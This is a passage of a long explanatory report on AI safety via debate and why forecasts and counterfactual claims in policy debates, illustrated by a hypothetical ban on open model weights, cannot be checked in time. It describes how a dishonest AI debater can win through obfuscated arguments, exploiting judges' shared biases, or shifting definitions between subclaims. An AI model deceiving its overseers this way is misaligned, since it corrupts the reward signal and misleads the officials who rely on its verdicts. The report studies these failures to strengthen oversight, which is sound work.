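# Factual Claims That Cannot Be Checked in Time in AI Debates over Policy

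## Why some factual claims in an AI policy debate cannot be checked in time

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model standing in for one, decides between them. The ruling then serves as a training signal. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, and researchers have since tried it mostly on questions with known answers. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) sorted claims about little-known technologies into true and false, then asked judges to rule on them.

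Policy questions fit this scheme less well because much of the argument over a law or a ban consists of forecasts and claims about cause and effect. The judge has to rule on these now, but the evidence that would settle them arrives years later or never.

### How debate works

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, which is easiest when a computer can check them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives numerical answers, formal proofs and test cases for code as examples. A report on public policy cannot be checked this way. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) used such a report as his example of work that people struggle to reward correctly, because they may not understand the science or the implications.

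Debate is one way to produce a reward for work of this kind. Under the original rules, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known any of this before the debate. Later variants change the roles but keep the idea. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a stronger model's proposed answer and a critic's argument, and the verdict becomes the reward for the answer.

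The method rests on the hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, a debater who expects the opponent to expose any falsehood does best by telling the truth. Irving and his co-authors treated this as an empirical question, but they also gave a theoretical reason to take it seriously. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. No judge could count them, but the debater can give a subtotal for each half of the range, and an opponent who disputes the total can point to the half with the wrong subtotal. They repeat this step on that half until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The full argument would be far too long to read, but the judge needs to follow only one path through it, provided that path ends at something the judge can check.

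Some arguments never reach a fact that anyone can check. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They also found that the halving procedure breaks down for simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater can pick the random events so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely, and they left open how to debate such cases. A forecast about society has much the same structure, with the added difficulty that nobody knows the simulation's rules. Later the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised a broader doubt, listing as an open question whether debate's central assumption holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements".

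### Facts and values in a policy question

Debaters often defend a large claim by breaking it into smaller ones, called subclaims. In one recent version, prover-estimator debate, one system supplies the subclaims and the other assigns each a probability. For a policy question, an obvious first step is to separate factual subclaims, about what is, will be or would be the case, from value subclaims, about what is worth wanting.

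Separating factual questions from value judgements is attractive because people with different values can still share standards of evidence. Michael argues that reasonable common norms for truthfulness seem achievable, but that a single debater cannot serve everyone's differing values. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute drew a similar boundary in 2025. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe, and limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research. The team excluded questions that involve value judgements and favoured areas where it expected people to have less systematic bias.

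For policy, this suggests a division of labour in which debate settles the facts and then voters or officials weigh them. Whether that works depends on which questions are in the factual branch of the debate. One of UK AISI's sample questions is what the right rule is for storing context in software that operates a computer. Someone can test an answer by building the software and measuring how it performs. Some factual questions in a policy debate are like this, but many are quite different.

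### An example: banning the release of model weights

Suppose a government must decide this month whether to impose a five-year ban on publicly releasing the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are a model's numerical parameters. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) explains that once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and modify the model. In July 2026, the technology site Techdirt described a possible attempt by the Trump administration to ban or limit such models. By September, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

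Two AI systems argue for and against the ban, and their dispute comes down to four claims:

- **K:** The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model.
- **F:** Without a ban, an attack that uses such a model and costs about $200 billion has a 15% chance of happening by 2035.
- **C:** The ban would cut that chance by at least 5 percentage points.
- **V:** The cut is worth the loss to open research.

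The figures in F and C are invented for the example, but the figure in K is real and comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the score of the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index that combines many tests, and looked for the first public closed model to reach the same score. It was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 93 days before his comparison of December 3, 2026. A judge with access to the index can redo the calculation in minutes.

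Debaters can still argue over K. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grew only because a month passed. The count also leaves out models that laboratories keep private. The choice of test matters even more. For hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a gap about twice as long, with a different open-weight model in the lead. That may be the better measure if the feared attack is a cyberattack. But the factual branch is working as it should here, because the debaters can reduce each of these disagreements to a published score or a date that the judge can look up.

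V belongs to the value branch. F and C belong to the factual branch with K, and the judge has nothing to look up.

### Settled too late, or never settled

In this report, a factual claim is uncheckable if nobody can learn whether it is true before the judge must rule. Claims are uncheckable for two reasons.

The answer to F will come too late. If the government declines the ban, everyone will know by the end of 2035 whether such an attack took place, but the decision is due this month. A training reward cannot wait that long either. Raschka's comparison includes three successive versions of Claude Fable within about six months, so a system trained now would be obsolete years before its reward arrived in 2035. Nor can a government sensibly wait for the evidence. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google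 DeepMind paper. If a harm is severe enough, people have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the AI capabilities that would cause it, because waiting would mean letting the harm happen first.

C has a deeper problem because it compares a future with the ban to one without it, and the government can choose only one. If *p*₀ is the chance of the attack by 2035 without the ban and *p*₁ is the chance with it, then F is the claim that *p*₀ = 0.15, and C is the claim that *p*₀ − *p*₁ ≥ 0.05. A policy's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it, and nobody ever observes both outcomes. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

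If the government adopts the ban and no attack follows, the ban may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. If an attack does follow, supporters of the ban can reply that the risk would otherwise have been even higher. If the government declines the ban and an attack happens, opponents can argue that the attackers would have carried it out anyway with a model released earlier or a stolen one. None of these replies is unreasonable, and waiting longer would not refute them.

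For some policies, researchers get around this by comparing many places with and without the policy. That approach works poorly for a ban on weights. Weights published in one country can be downloaded in another, so a country without the ban is a poor stand-in for a world without it. It is also unclear how much of a ban would take effect. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement one at all, and the size of *p*₁ depends heavily on the answer.

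Many claims depend both on results that arrive too late and on a comparison that no one can observe. As worded, C is one of them, since even the half of it that people will eventually observe runs to 2035. A claim that the ban would halve downloads of leading open-weight models in its first month has only the second problem. The download figures under the ban would be available within weeks, but there would never be figures for the same month without a ban.

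F can also change category. It describes a world without a ban, so if the government adopts one, F can never be settled. A ruling in favour of the ban, if the government follows it, therefore rules out the only possible test of one of the main arguments for the ban.

### What a single outcome shows about a probability

Now suppose the government declines the ban and 2035 ends without an attack. Even then, nobody can tell whether the 15% in F was right, because an attack would probably not happen whether its chance was 5%, 15% or 30%.

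A single period without an attack is weak evidence for choosing between forecasts such as 15% and 30%. Suppose a judge starts with equal credence in each. The forecasts imply probabilities of 0.85 and 0.70 that no attack happens, so by Bayes' rule the judge's credence in the 15% forecast should rise from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.70), or about 55%. If the attack had happened, it should have fallen to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or one third. That is a larger shift, but the attack would have favoured a forecast of 90% even more strongly. The forecast best supported by a single outcome is always 0% or 100%, so a forecast of 15% can never be the best supported, even when it is exactly right.

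Long records are more informative. If a forecaster's 15% claims come true about 15% of the time, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. Telling 15% apart from 10% takes around 200 independent claims, the point at which the 5-point gap is about twice the standard error. Attacks costing $200 billion are too rare to supply that many. A long record on other subjects would be evidence about the forecaster in general, but it would not show whether this forecast was sound. A scoring rule, which grades a stated probability against the outcome, can give a forecaster a reason to be honest even about a one-off event, but the grade does not show whether the probability was right.

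The same arithmetic makes C harder to check than it first appears. Suppose an observer could watch two futures, one with the ban and one without. If the true chances of an attack are 10% and 15%, the observer would see no attack in either future at least 75% of the time, and would then learn almost nothing about the ban's effect. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points with the same margin as before would take about 350 futures of each kind.

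### Expensive truths and missing truths

F and C may still be factual claims, unlike V, even if they cannot be checked in time. A commenter beneath the post by UK AISI drew a similar distinction in a discussion of whether hard philosophical questions would defeat debate. The commenter distinguished questions where "there is a ground truth but it's expensive to compute" from questions where "there is literally no ground truth" and people can only deliberate about what they want, and put ethics in the second group. The commenter thought questions of the first kind could also cause trouble for debate, but that the trouble would show up sooner on technical topics than in philosophy.

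F and C have factual answers that are hard to find out: whether the attack will happen by 2035, and whether the ban lowers the chance by 5 points. Evidence for judging both claims includes how quickly open-weight models improve and how many would-be attackers lack only a capable model. V seems more like a question without a factual answer. Two people could agree on every fact about the ban and still disagree about V, and no observation would show that one of them had made a mistake.

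More computation can settle the count of primes, but no amount of computation this month will reveal what happens in 2035, and settling C would require a second copy of history, run under the other policy. A sceptic might add that if chance partly governs the world, there is no fact about whether a particular attack would have happened under that policy. C avoids this objection because it concerns chances rather than a particular attack, but it assumes there are facts about such chances.

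If F and C have true answers, a judge can get them wrong and reward a debater for a falsehood that may never be discovered. The judge could instead decline to rule. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also warned that debate is useless if the winning strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. In the example, a judge who never ruled on uncheckable claims would give the government little besides K, and the government would still have to decide by the end of the month.

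### Four views of what the judge should do

There are four main views of how a judge should handle claims like F and C.

- The judge should rule on the argument, and credit whichever case best survives attack, much as formal work on debate treats human judgments "as defining what is correct", in the words of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).
- The judge should ask the debaters for probabilities, and reward them in a way that makes it pay to report what they really believe.
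- The judge should look at early indicators, and replace the distant outcome with something measurable soon, such as how often criminals already use open-weight models.
- The judge should treat the claims as matters of judgment, and pass them on under that label to the people who answer for the decision.

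## The view that the judge should rule on the argument

Supporters of this view would handle F and C like any other factual claim. The debaters break each claim into smaller ones until a person can assess them, and the judge rules for whoever has the better argument, without waiting until 2035.

### What debate was meant to deliver

Debate has always asked judges to rule on arguments without access to outcomes. The safety case sketch by UK AISI describes debate as a shortcut to the answer of a larger process, called M. M would produce every possible argument and counterargument about a question and ask a human judge, or a simulation of one, to rule at the end of every branch. Running M would take far too much computation, so the two debaters follow a single path through the tree of arguments, and each tries to steer towards branches it can win. The team compares this to Go, where one game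 between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, even though the players explore only one of countless possible games. The speaker in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, described a similar aim, that every answer the judge relies on should ultimately rest on something a person has fully understood.

The case for trusting such a system then requires debate to reach nearly the same answers as M, and M's answers to be mostly true. For F, M would work through everything people know today about past attacks, criminals' skills and the pace of AI progress. Supporters can fairly say that nobody could do better this month. No rival method can show the judge what will happen in 2035 either.

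Under this view, the judge also does not have to sort claims into checkable and uncheckable ones before ruling. If uncheckable claims had their own rules, a debater losing an argument over a claim would have a reason to call it uncheckable.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) make this standard precise in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They treat human judgment as an oracle, which in the theory of computation is a black box that answers a question in a single step. Write O(*u*) for the oracle's yes or no to a question *u*. The correct answer to a larger question *x* is yes if there is an argument *y*, of limited length, that a checking procedure accepts after consulting the oracle about its steps:

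L(*x*) = 1 exactly when some *y* exists with Checkᴼ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

For F, "correct" therefore means that there is an argument for F whose steps people would accept. The definition does not mention 2035, and L(F) stays the same whether or not the attack happens. L(F) could depend on who the people are, since a panel of security officials and a panel of software developers might accept different steps.

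The theory also assumes that people would accept an argument for the right answer and none for the wrong one. Forecasts can easily violate that assumption. One analyst compares the coming decade with the record of ordinary cyberattacks and gets 5%. Another compares the decade with earlier periods when a powerful tool suddenly became cheap and gets 15%. If people would accept every step of both arguments, the theory gives no correct answer for F.

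### Obfuscated arguments

A debater may be able to cheat even with a perfectly reliable oracle. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to find. They called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no fix for it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number *x* that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that *x* is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot tell which one and has to guess which range to challenge. If the guess is wrong, the opponent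 can truthfully defend everything in that range, and the honest debater loses.

A debater could use the same trick to argue that the chance of the attack in F is negligible. The debater would list ten sectors, such as electricity, banking and hospitals, and claim for each that no attack through it could plausibly cost $200 billion. The opponent may have good general reasons to think one of the ten claims is wrong but not know which.

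The same three researchers avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up the shortcut of following a single path through the argument.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Their newer protocol keeps the single path but gives the two systems different jobs. The prover builds the argument. The estimator does not have to find the flaw in it, only to state how likely each piece is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

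1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover calls that probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a verdict on the larger claim. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
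5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2 on that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. Let *p* be the estimator's probability for the current claim and *v* the verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Let *s* be +1 if the prover calls *p* too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. With *k* levels still to go, the prover receives

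*r*ᵏ × *s* × (*v* − *p*),

where *r* is a fixed number below 1, so the stakes rise as the debate approaches the human judgment. The prover also receives an opening payment of *r*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels of breakdown, if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

An estimator that misstates the probability of the main claim must therefore either misstate those of the subclaims to match, and lose when a person rules at the end, or give accurate probabilities at an earlier step and lose for being inconsistent.

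### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this game. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can win. If the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim, and the breakdown is stable in a sense explained below, its expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. The parameter ρ measures stability, and the protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ.

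The second, soundness, is that lying does not pay on average. For every strategy the prover might adopt, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward below

Pr[prover's answer is correct]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. The estimator's cost grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per level, so a debater can offer only a few at a time. Soundness does not require stability. An unstable argument can stop an honest prover from winning, but it does not help a dishonest one.

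Stability limits how much a breakdown can magnify small errors. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. The breakdown is ρ-stable if the verdict on the larger claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε. In symbols, if *z*\* is the list of correct answers to the subclaims and *z* is a list drawn from the estimator's probabilities, then

Pr[*z*ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ\*] ≤ ε for every *i* implies Pr[verdict(*z*) ≠ verdict(*z*\*)] ≤ ρε.

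For example, suppose a claim stands if at least *t* of its *q* subclaims hold, and all of them do. To overturn it, the estimator must mark *q* − *t* + 1 subclaims false at once. Its error on each subclaim is at most ε, so it can overturn the claim with probability at most *q*ε/(*q* − *t* + 1). That gives ρ = 1.5 for a claim that needs two subclaims out of three, and ρ = 10 for one that needs ten out of ten.

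These results are from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the 2025 theorem by changing its stability condition. The earlier condition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given the results drawn for the previous ones, and the theorem required errors to halve at every level (ρ = 1/2). The new condition limits only the error on each subclaim separately, so the estimator's errors can be correlated. For example, the estimator could give a 95% chance that ten true subclaims are all true and a 5% chance that they are all false. Each subclaim's probability is then off by only 5 points, but a majority vote over the ten also fails 5% of the time. Under the new condition, ρ is therefore at least 1 for any argument that could fail. If ρ is above 1, the reward that an honest prover can count on falls with every extra level.

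### Claim F in two rounds

The 15% in F is separate from the estimator's probability, which is its estimate of how likely F is to be correct. Here, "correct" means that people would accept the argument for F. No argument could establish exactly 15%, so in this example F means a chance between 10% and 20%.

Suppose an honest prover argues for F from three kinds of evidence: the record of past cyberattacks, tests of what current models can do, and estimates by security specialists. Each subclaim states that one kind of evidence supports a figure in the range, and F stands if at least two of the three subclaims hold. People would accept all three. The argument has one level of subclaims, so *d* = 1, and since ρ = 1.5, *r* = 2/3. The estimator wrongly gives F a probability of 40%.

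| Stage | What happens | Prover's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The prover answers that F is correct. The estimator gives it 40%. | (2/3)² × 0.4 = 0.18 |
| Round 1 | The prover calls 40% too low and offers the three subclaims. The estimator gives a 40% chance that all three are true, and a 20% chance to each of the three ways in which only one is. | (2/3) × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0 |
| Round 2 | Each subclaim now has a probability of 60%. The prover picks one and calls 60% too low. A person accepts the subclaim. | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |

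The prover expects 0.58 in total. If the estimator had given F 100% from the start, the prover would have received only the opening payment of (2/3)², or 0.44, so the estimator lost 0.13 by misstating F. Telling the truth about the subclaims in round 1 would not have helped the estimator. The prover would have collected (2/3) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.40 in that round and nothing in round 2, leaving the total at 0.58.

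The dishonest prover with the ten sectors claims that the chance of an attack is negligible. One of the ten subclaims is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim 0% and each subclaim 90%, because exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be it. The prover gets no opening payment, and nothing in round 1 because the estimator has been consistent. In round 2 the prover picks a sector and calls 90% too low. Nine times in ten this gains 0.1, and one time in ten it loses 0.9, for an average of zero. The obfuscated argument therefore earns nothing on average, even though the estimator never finds the flaw.

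This protection is weaker than it may look for a government making a single decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that honesty is rewarded on average over many questions, not that the judge will identify the right side on each one. They also show only that a suitable estimator exists. Their method for constructing it is impossible to carry out because it needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find such an estimator some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that the estimator's calibration did not reliably improve in the first trained version of the protocol, which used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They do not treat this as a refutation.

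### Forecasts that depend on exact figures

A forecast of an attack often depends on a chain of steps. For example, a model becomes capable enough, its developer publishes the weights, criminals use it, defences fail, and the losses reach $200 billion. If each of these five steps has a 68% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 15%. At 73% per step it rises to 21%, and at 63% it falls to just under 10%. An argument for F like this may need all five figures to be right to within about 5 percentage points, and a breakdown that needs all five of its subclaims has ρ = 5.

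With *r* still at 2/3, the protocol would fail an honest prover who used this chain. The estimator could give F 0% and each of the five subclaims 80%, on the basis that exactly one is false. The prover would then gain only 0.2, at the end, when a person accepted the subclaim it had picked. An honest estimator would have lost 0.44, so the estimator does better by lying. Setting *r* to 1/5 removes the incentive to lie, but it cuts the honest prover's guaranteed reward to 0.04, and to 0.0016 if the argument needs three levels of breakdown. The gap in reward between a prover that is always right and one that is always wrong shrinks too, so developers would need many more debates to train on the weaker signal.

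Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard arguments this delicate as inherently unreliable. They point to the practice in scientific reviews of dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. That is a sensible rule for deciding what to believe, but a true forecast may have only a delicate argument to support it. UK AISI describes the result as safe but not useful, since the protocol returns no answer to an unstable question. In the example, if the government would impose the ban only after a ruling that the danger is real, the weights can still be released when the protocol gives no answer.

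The condition also makes an honest reassurance harder to defend than an honest warning, whatever the actual level of risk. A prover who argues that at least one of ten sectors is vulnerable has ρ = 1 at that level, because the estimator must deny every vulnerable sector to overturn the claim. A prover who argues that none of the ten is vulnerable has ρ = 10, because one doubtful sector is enough to overturn the claim.

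The 2025 version of the paper proposed making arguments more stable by supporting each judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. By the formula above, a majority vote over many pieces that all point the right way has a ρ of about 2. But the protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, and if it is not, the vote may repeat a shared mistake. Independence is therefore necessary for safety as well as usefulness. The three kinds of evidence for F may not be independent, even though they look separate, because security specialists will have read the attack records and the test results before making their estimates.

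### Errors that people share

All the guarantees so far concern how well debate reproduces human judgment. They don't show that human judgment is right about the future, and neither does the reward in the last round. Suppose it is false that a criminal gang with a good open-weight model could shut down a country's payment system for a month, but people would accept the claim. When a person accepts it, a more accurate estimator that gives the claim 10% loses 0.9, while one that gives it 100% loses nothing. The training rewards a system for predicting what people will accept, and debate faithfully reproduces M's wrong answer.

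A prover can exploit such errors. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) introduced the protocol to a wider audience, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one goes to the judge, so it can pick wording that suits it. People might doubt both that "criminals will break into the grid" and that "the grid's defences will fail", without rejecting the cheerful opposite of either. An estimator could try to predict these reactions, but they may contradict each other, and the prover can then penalise it either for disagreeing with people or for being inconsistent. Irving replied that systematic bias can make M itself unsafe, regardless of whether training reproduces it. He called this a big issue and hoped that better protocols could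 withstand some kinds of bias. Researchers are also looking for protocols that report uncertainty where human judgment is unreliable.

UK AISI expects judges' random errors to average out over the course of training, leaving only systematic ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It studies debaters who must learn how the judge reasons from the verdicts. They never see the true answers, so they cannot tell a mistaken verdict from a sound one. The paper constructs problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, where *d* now stands for that number. On these problems, *k* wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each round, the number of mistakes eventually grows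 only about as fast as the number of wrong answers shown.

In that result, an adversary can choose which verdicts are wrong. But in a simpler example, the wrong verdicts occur at random, and every strategy still makes at least 1.5 mistakes on average per wrong verdict. With a perfect judge, one strategy makes fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debates continue. These problems show that an occasional bad ruling on a forecast could lead to errors on many other questions, but they were built to be hard and do not show how often this would happen in real training.

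### Truths learned from many examples

The theory of debate usually assumes that AI systems are better than people at computation. Lechner and colleagues think AI systems' advantage is more likely to be that they have learned facts about the world that people have not. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

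This matters for F because an AI system might forecast attacks well for the same reason. After learning from thousands of past incidents, it could recognise that present conditions resemble those before a large attack but be unable to explain why in steps that a person could judge. UK AISI concedes in its 2025 safety case sketch that some truths might be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples, which would reduce the range of questions that debate can answer. It gives research taste in AI as a likely example, and adds that turning such knowledge into step-by-step arguments might require very large trees.

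A system with this kind of knowledge could lose a debate about F to an opponent with a tidier argument but a worse forecast. The judge would have followed the rules, and M would lead to the same ruling because it contains only arguments that people can assess.

The team worries more about the opposite failure, where a false claim has a convincing argument. A debater might define a term differently in different subclaims. In a debate over F, "an attack that uses an open-weight model" could include any fraud with a machine-written email in a subclaim about how often attacks happen, but only attacks that would be impossible without the model in a subclaim about how much they cost. A person who sees one subclaim at a time could reasonably accept both. Some versions of debate let the opponent cross-examine a debater about such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

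### Bringing in data and software

Supporters can reply that debate was only meant to speed up reasoning that people already trust, and that this reasoning need not be all opinion. Some branches of the argument can end in a database or a program. The judge could assess the record of past attacks by querying a list of incidents and losses instead of relying on memory. A program could combine the chances of the five steps, which people tend to do badly in their heads. People could test the program on cases they understand and then use it on larger ones, so fewer branches would depend on unaided judgment.

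This would remove many ordinary errors from a debate about F, and it would make the shifting definition harder to hide, because a database query needs a fixed meaning of "attack". It helps less with predicting future attacks from past ones. A database can show how often attacks of a given size occurred over the last twenty years, and a program can extend the trend to 2035. Someone still has to decide whether those years are a good guide to a decade in which criminals can download far more capable models, and the debaters can only argue about that before a human judge who does not know the answer either.

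## The view that the judge should ask for probabilities

Supporters of this view would have each debater state its credence (its degree of belief, as a probability) that an attack will happen by 2035 without the ban, rather than ask the judge to rule on whether the chance is 15%. For C, each debater would also give a second credence, assuming the ban is in place.

A verdict leaves out much of what the government needs. If the judge rules that F is false, the chance of an attack could still be 2% or 40%, and those two chances call for very different policies. Officials can also use a probability to calculate expected losses. A 15% chance of an attack that would cost $200 billion is an expected loss of $30 billion. Cutting that chance by 5 percentage points is worth $10 billion, which officials can weigh against the loss to open research. If the outcome ever becomes known, they can score the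 probability against it.

Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues illustrate in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

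### Numbers compared with words

Friedman and his co-authors also measured how much such wording reduces accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands that match common ways of expressing uncertainty, and rounded each forecast to the middle of its band. A phrase like "we assess" only separates likely from unlikely, which gives two bands, so forecasts of 15% and 45% both became 25%. They then used the Brier score (defined in the next part of this section) to compare the errors before and after rounding.

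| Wording | Bands | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, top forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We assess" | 2 | 31.4% | 562% |
| Low, moderate or high confidence | 3 | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven phrases, equal bands | 7 | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven phrases, 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 7 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The top forecasters are the best 2% from each year. Their percentages are so high partly because their errors were small to begin with.

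This is good evidence against a two-way verdict, but much weaker evidence against a careful vocabulary of seven phrases, because rounding to seven levels made most forecasters only very slightly less accurate. Nobody in the tournament forecast in words, so rounding the forecasts only approximates what analysts do. The average forecast also came 76 days before its question closed, so the study doesn't show that anyone can tell a 15% chance from a 20% chance ten years ahead.

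### Scores that reward honesty

To score a forecast, let *o* be 1 if the attack happens and 0 if it does not, and let *r* be the reported probability. The Brier loss is (*o* − *r*)², so lower is better. A debater whose true credence is *p* expects to lose

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The debater cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is zero only when *r* = *p*, so the debater minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual credence. With a credence of 15%, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.1275, while a report of 50% has an expected loss of 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

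The logarithmic score is also proper. Its loss is −ln *r* if the attack happens and −ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. For the same debater, the expected loss is 0.42 for reporting 15% and 0.69 for reporting 50%. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If a debater reports 0% and the attack happens, the Brier loss is 1 but the logarithmic loss is infinite.

Some rules that look reasonable reward lying. If the loss were the distance between *o* and *r*, a debater with a credence of 15% would expect to lose 0.15 + 0.7*r*, so it would do best to report 0%.

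Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a less obvious flaw in a scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now, and otherwise the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74% for those two weeks. The rule would have the same flaw for a question about F, because only an attack could close the question early.

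### What a late score can show

Even a proper scoring rule can give two serious forecasters nearly the same expected score. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 15%, and one debater reports 15% while the other reports 9.8%. The second debater's expected loss is higher by only (0.15 − 0.098)², or about 0.0027. But the difference between their reports amounts to about $10 billion in expected damage, as much as the entire benefit of the ban under C.

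The rival will probably have the better score in 2035, because there is an 85% chance of no attack, in which case the rival loses 0.010 and the accurate debater loses 0.023. If there is an attack, the accurate debater does better, losing 0.72 to the rival's 0.81. As with calibration, it would take a record of hundreds of similar forecasts to reliably tell the two debaters apart.

The problem is worse for C, because nobody can ever score both of its credences. A later section takes up the separate question of whether forecasts that assume a policy can reveal its effect.

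Officials can still record the debaters' credences now and score them in 2035. That would help them assess the method, but it gives a developer nothing to train on today. Distant scores may not motivate people much either. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster on a question that would earn many points if the answer was yes but could not resolve to no for about five years. The forecaster wrote that by then "I wouldn't care".

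Outcomes that arrive quickly can also be a poor training signal, because each one is partly luck. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, simulated the problem with school arithmetic questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One small model earned more reward the closer it came to the right answer. For another, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance, drew a yes or no at random with that chance, and rewarded the model for being close to 100 after a yes and 0 after a no. After training, the first model was right about 75% of the time and the second about 65%, slightly less often than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

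In October 2026, Levy added that a feature of the training method weakens these outcome-based results because it has since been found to harm calibration. Levy had more success rewarding models for matching prediction-market prices, but that method compares a model's forecasts with other people's forecasts instead of with what happened.

### Checking credences against each other

A judge who cannot check a credence against the outcome can still check it against the debater's other credences. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that credences are coherent exactly when nobody can make a sure profit by combining bets at the odds they imply. Economists call such a combination a Dutch book.

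Prover-estimator debate already contains bets of this kind. Before it is scaled for the round, the prover's payoff is what a trader would gain by buying or selling a bet on the claim at the estimator's price. However, a human judgment, rather than an event, settles the last bet.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks for coherence. Three of them work as follows for a debater who gives the attack in F a 15% chance:

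- Negation: the credences that the attack will and won't happen must add up to 100%, so the debater must give "no attack" 85%.
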